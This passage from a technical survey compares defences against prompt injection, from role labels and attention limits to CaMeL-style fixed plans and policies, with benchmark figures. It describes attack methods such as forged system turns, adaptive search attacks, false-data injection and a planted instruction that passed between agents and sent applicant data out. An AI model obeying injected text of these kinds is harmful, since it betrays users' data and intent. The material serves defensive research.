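Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. On the BIPIA text attacks, the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.5% for Mistral 7B but only from 18.3% to 14.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. ASIDE helped less against malicious users. It lowered the success rate by about nine points on two benchmarks of direct attacks, by 2.7 points on a third, and not at all on a fourth. ISE did little better than the ordinary model on most of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Wu and colleagues reported.

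Part of the explanation may be that ISE's label fades in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the vectors at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With both ISE and ASIDE, the classifiers were perfectly accurate at the first layer. In later layers, accuracy with ISE fell to roughly that of the ordinary model, while accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher.

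They also checked that the model uses the rotation. In 1,000 cases, they gave the injected text the unrotated vectors of an instruction and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the label affects behaviour, but the model still sometimes followed the injection when the label was correct.

### Labels combined with separate encoding

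Yang and colleagues tested whether separate encoding adds anything to these methods. They used three released models that share a base model and instruction tuning. One uses ISE, one uses ASIDE and one uses neither. The table shows accuracy on ordinary tasks and the success rates of four attacks, all in per cent. "Default" and "separate" refer to how the tokenizer encoded the untrusted text.

| | Neither, default | Neither, separate | ISE, default | ISE, separate | ASIDE, default | ASIDE, separate |
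|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Plain instruction | 7.4 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookalike user turn | 74.0 | 74.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Forged user turn | 61.1 | 60.8 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Forged system turn | 98.0 | 66.6 | 20.6 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both kinds of label greatly reduced the success of the lookalike attack, which separate encoding cannot affect. A label covers all of the untrusted text, whether or not it looks like a template.

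ASIDE stopped almost all the attacks, leaving nothing for separate encoding to improve. But the ASIDE model was 11.4 points less accurate on ordinary tasks, a much larger loss than one would expect from its developers' tests. In those tests, most models did about as well with ASIDE as without it on general requests, although Mistral's score on one measure of usefulness fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Yang and colleagues tested only one ASIDE model, so the loss may be smaller on others. A developer would have to measure it on the tasks that matter to them.

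On the ISE model, separate encoding cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%. The model without any label stood at 66.6%, so ISE with separate encoding gave almost no protection against forged system turns. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase. They attributed a similar increase on other models to the instruction ending up inside the message that the model is answering, and the same may have happened here. Two defences that each help alone can therefore work badly together, and an operator who adds separate encoding to a model with role labels should test the combination.

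### Limiting attention to untrusted text

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes the Provenance-Aware Transformer, which uses labels to restrict how the network combines information. The application assigns every token to one of four rings: 0 for the system message, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. As in ISE, the model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's vector. A learned multiplier keeps this signal from shrinking as it passes through the network.

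The main change is in attention. An ordinary model gives each pair of positions a score and turns the scores into weights, so that a higher score means more influence. The new design adds a number that depends only on the two rings:

score = ordinary score + *B*(ring of the reader, ring of the text being read)

Training adjusts the 16 values of *B*. At the start of the alignment stage, 14 of them are zero and the other two are large negative numbers, which apply when the model's own output or the user's text draws on ring 3.

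Suppose a model choosing its next word can draw on one trusted and one untrusted position, each with an ordinary score of 2. Without *B*, each gets half the weight. If *B* adds −5 to the untrusted position's score, that position's weight falls to e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.7%. However, an attacker who found text with an ordinary score of 7 would bring it back to half. Only setting *B* to minus infinity would rule this out, but the model would then be unable to read the untrusted text.

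Zhang and colleagues trained four models in this way and tested them on four sets of indirect injections. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on every set. When they set *B* to zero in the trained Llama-3-8B, the success rate on their main test rose to 72%, compared with 32.5% for the original model. The role vectors alone evidently didn't protect the model. Perhaps the model had learned little about resisting injections because *B* had kept it from reading them during training.

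### What the evaluation labelled as untrusted

These results depend heavily on which text had the untrusted label. Zhang and colleagues made each training example by inserting an attack at a random position in a harmless passage. They labelled the attack as ring 3 and the surrounding passage as ring 2, the label for permitted content. They built their main test set the same way.

In practice, an application can label an email as external, but it can't identify which sentence in it is malicious. Software that could label only the malicious sentence could delete it instead. The main test therefore assumes that the attack has already been found, which is the hard part of the problem. The comparison with ordinary training is also unfair, because the ordinarily trained model had to find the injection without a label.

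Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling outside content as untrusted. If the application labels the whole email this way, the model can hardly read any of it, and the assistant that adds meetings to a calendar would miss the time and place along with the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content in ring 3 as strongly as an injected instruction, and suggest finer labels or an additional detector for applications that need such content.

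They don't say how they labelled the other three test sets. If they labelled only the injections, the same objection applies. If they labelled whole documents, the low attack success rates could mean that the model ignored the documents, since an attack counts as successful only when the answer matches what the attacker wanted. Their test of general usefulness doesn't settle this, because it consists of ordinary user requests.

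A related problem is that a test with jailbreak prompts put them in ring 3. The Provenance-Aware models never complied, but real jailbreak prompts usually come from the user, whose text is in ring 2, where the design suppresses nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks that used full access to Llama-3-8B's weights. GCG succeeded 50.71% of the time on the original model, 3.19% after the same training without the new parts, and 1.44% with them. Neural Exec succeeded 48.44%, 19.69% and 1.56% of the time according to the results table, but the paper's text gives 47.81% for the original model and 0.87% for the new design.

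The drop is large in either version, but the attacks seem to have been fairly weak. Each searched for a single string that would work across many cases, and GCG succeeded against the undefended model only half the time, compared with at least 97% of cases against most of the undefended models in the StruQ and Meta-SecAlign tests. An attack designed to overcome the negative values in *B*, on documents labelled as untrusted throughout, would be a more informative test.

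### Attacks adapted to trained defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew the defence and could keep trying. Their automated attacks generate text, run it against the defended model, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the most successful attempts. Another version uses the scores to train the attacking model.

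StruQ failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign had allowed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an automated search for attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against defences that only added instructions or delimiters to the prompt.

The attacker who defeated StruQ could add text only to the data section. Most of the successful texts imitated messages from the system in ordinary words, and the model obeyed them even though StruQ's separators were still in the right places. Role labels have the same limit. The server sets the label and no text can change it, but the model learned to obey the label from examples. That training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data, without the guarantee a database gives that it will never execute a bound value.

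Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Training that searched for the most damaging attack at every step did make image models robust, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train on simple injections prepared in advance. Searching for a strong attack on every training example would take far more computation, but Chen and colleagues point to newer projects that are attempting this kind of training.

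The adaptive tests measure whether an attack exists, not how often real attackers would find one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and some of the attacks used scores that a stranger sending an email would never see. But people with much less information also did well. In a public competition with more than 500 participants, at least one participant succeeded on every case in a set where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

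ISE, ASIDE and the Provenance-Aware Transformer were not among the 12 defences. ASIDE's low attack success rates come from tests with fixed attacks in single exchanges, as did the low rates first reported for StruQ. Until somebody runs a comparable search against ASIDE, its near-zero results in Yang and colleagues' test are best read as evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

### Figures for a commercial model

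Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives success rates for repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

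If the attempts had been independent, eight would have reached 79%, since 1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79. It actually took up to 200, which suggests that some situations are easy to attack and that nearly every attack fails in others. For an operator, the kind of task therefore matters as much as the model. The figures cover Anthropic's whole system, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from training on roles.

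In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also reported that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview in tests of attacks on agents more generally.

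## Rules enforced outside the model

Even with a role label on every token, how far untrusted text is followed depends on the model, but ordinary software can take over part of that control. David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that restrict what the system can do and don't use a language model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. Under this rule, a model that reads email from strangers gets no access to privileged tools.

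But an email assistant needs both the untrusted text and the tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) therefore proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model can instruct the software to display "summary 1" to the user without receiving the summary's contents.

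In this design, an attacker can still change the data the plan uses. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

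```
email = get_last_email()
address = extract(email, "Bob's address")
send_email(to=address, text="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

The system then works in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. It has not seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
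3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The address gets the same label as the email because it came from there.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The program has no step that forwards an inbox, and nothing in the email can add one. The attacker might still get his own address into the second line, which the policy in step 4 is meant to catch.

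Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Each policy is a small function that receives the proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy can therefore stop a private document from being sent to a trusted colleague who has no right to see it.

### The plan as a prepared statement

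CaMeL's program plays the part of the command in a prepared statement, and the email and address are the values bound later. If *r* is the user's request and *v* is the untrusted text, the difference from an ordinary agent is roughly:

- Ordinary agent: run(plan(*r* + *v*))
- CaMeL: run(plan(*r*), *v*)

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls can only follow a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't create a new branch.

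CaMeL's guarantee is narrower than the one in SQL. A database stores or compares a bound value, but the quarantined model reads the text and can produce a wrong answer. CaMeL therefore needs policies as well as a fixed plan, and these resemble the permissions on a database account more than anything in a prepared statement. A programmer can also review a prepared statement once and use it for years, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes a new program for every request.

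### Numbers and choices instead of text

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing any untrusted data, which seriously limits it in some jobs. For example, a programming agent can't do much about a bug report if it doesn't know where the bug is. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass on information only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices among options the developer wrote. None of these can contain an instruction in the attacker's words. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

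They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots.

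In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers. A planning model that has not read the report uses this output to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one, but can return only the plan's number.

The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded, in per cent.

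| Agent | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, defended | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Calendar | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

The restriction does not reduce performance when a few numbers or time slots contain everything the task needs. But it makes the bug-fixing agent succeed about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the written explanation in a bug report. The developer also has to find a suitable set of fields for each task, which took considerable experimenting for bug fixing.

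These types have close equivalents in SQL's number placeholders and lists of permitted columns. The three methods compare as follows.

| | Prepared statement | CaMeL | Type-directed separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed first | The command | The program written from the user's request | The fields and their permitted types |
| Bound later | Any values | Text from tools, and values extracted from it | Numbers, yes-or-no answers, listed choices |
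| Guarantee | No value becomes part of the command | No value adds a step to the program | No text by the attacker reaches the privileged model |
| Left to the attacker | The value | The values, within the policies, and the choice of branch | The choice among permitted values |

### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL developers' own result on AgentDojo, where the system solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. With GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

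Independent tests have found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Turning the policies on reduced task completion from 66.7% to 37.5% on GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% on MiMo-v2.5. Among all the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 succeeded with them.

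In that test, the fixed plan gave most of the protection. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. This result depends on what the attacks try to do. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so the plan alone was normally enough to stop it.

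Committing to a plan in advance seems to lower task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to several others. It lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent needed a step that wasn't in the plan it had made before seeing the data.

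People also have to write and maintain the policies, and the system asks the user for approval whenever a policy can't settle a case. Willison worries that users who see too many of these requests will approve everything.

### Tasks that leave the plan to the text

Some requests can't be turned into a useful plan in advance, because the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that read instructions from the file and could call any tool to carry them out. The plan was fixed, but it permitted almost anything, and two attacks succeeded with the policies off. A stored procedure undoes the protection of a prepared statement in the same way if it runs a bound value as a new command.

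Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, handles such requests explicitly. When the privileged model writes the program, before it sees any untrusted text, it can declare that a particular untrusted value may be used for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about where data comes from can forbid all payments based on files, but it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one.

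Attackers also do best with requests like these. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the text. People often delegate this way to avoid spelling out the details. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept the restriction and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

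### False data

An attacker may not need to change the plan. In the shopping agent, someone who writes most of a product's reviews controls both medians, and restricting the reviews to numbers doesn't prevent this. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous kind of false data, untrusted text that passes for information the agent relies on, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent still does the task its user requested, but with false information from the attacker. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time against an undefended agent, while false data succeeded 49.1% of the time.

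CaMeL's fixed plan cut the success rate of false-data attacks to 25.0%, and its normal policies cut it to 23.1%. A strict mode, which also labels values that depend indirectly on untrusted text, stopped all of these attacks. But the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks in that mode, compared with 86.5% without a defense.

Another approach restricts what each planned step may act on. *CapLite* (2026) describes an agent that ties the arguments of its planned calls to the user's request. This suits a request that names the recipient and amount, but it can't supply details the user left for the agent to find.

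### Source labels as the point of trust

CaMeL's policies are only as reliable as the labels they check. Narisetty and colleagues write that every such system depends on how labels are first assigned, and they found this step poorly specified in all the systems they reviewed. These systems usually treat everything the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text gets the user's own authority when the user pastes it in.

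Labels can also disappear while the program runs. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, which let untrusted data past the normal policies. They concluded that this was a bug and reported it. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made it count as trusted. They also found that CaMeL doesn't update a variable's label when the interpreter skips a step that would have changed the variable, even though the unchanged value can reveal the condition that caused the skip.

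Another failure, which resembles second-order SQL injection, occurs when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, wrote a plan that included the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

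Their solution resembles a parameterised query. Each request between agents has one field for instructions and another for values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two fields. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent had passed from one agent to another as an instruction.

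### Tests against attackers who adapt

Nearly all of these attack figures come from fixed sets of attacks. Trained defences such as StruQ also looked strong against fixed sets until researchers attacked them adaptively, and Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the same could happen to defences outside the model. Nobody had yet tested those defences independently in a comparable way, although the developers of some systems had tried adaptive attacks on their own work.

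Progent is a tool that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. In a preliminary test with a small open-weight model, it reduced the attack success rate on part of AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, but this was a single handwritten attack on a weak model, and the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

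It is reasonable to expect these defences to hold up better than trained ones, because persuasive text can't make an interpreter allow a call that its rules forbid. The attacker has to look instead for a mislabelled value, a careless policy or a harmful use of a permitted action. Ma and colleagues' tests give this expectation some further support. They used an automated attacker, whose only feedback was whether each attempt worked, against five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini. It found successful attacks against all of them except Progent.

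Results also depend on the implementation. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a check on shell commands, based on CaMeL's principle, that did not clearly reduce successful attacks, though this finding does not extend to CaMeL itself. On a set of newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, 2.5% compared with 17.5% for no defence, but it completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. An operator who can tolerate an occasional successful attack might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but one whose agent can move large sums of money probably should not.

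### When the user is the attacker

All these systems protect a user from someone else's text. They do little against jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker. CaMeL trusts the user's request and builds its plan from it, so a jailbreaking user's instruction is already in the trusted part of the system. Jacob and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their threat model.

Rules on actions also have little to check when a model writes forbidden instructions, because the harm is done as soon as the user reads them. An agent that sends money must call a tool, and the interpreter can block that call. Narisetty and colleagues point out a similar gap when the user is the victim, since a poisoned document can produce a misleading summary without any tool call. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from its aims.

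A policy can partly cover the final answer. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to detect unsafe data entering the reply, which could help a user whose assistant has read a poisoned document. A rule about sources would not stop a jailbreak, however, because the request is correctly labeled and the forbidden text comes from what the model learned in training.
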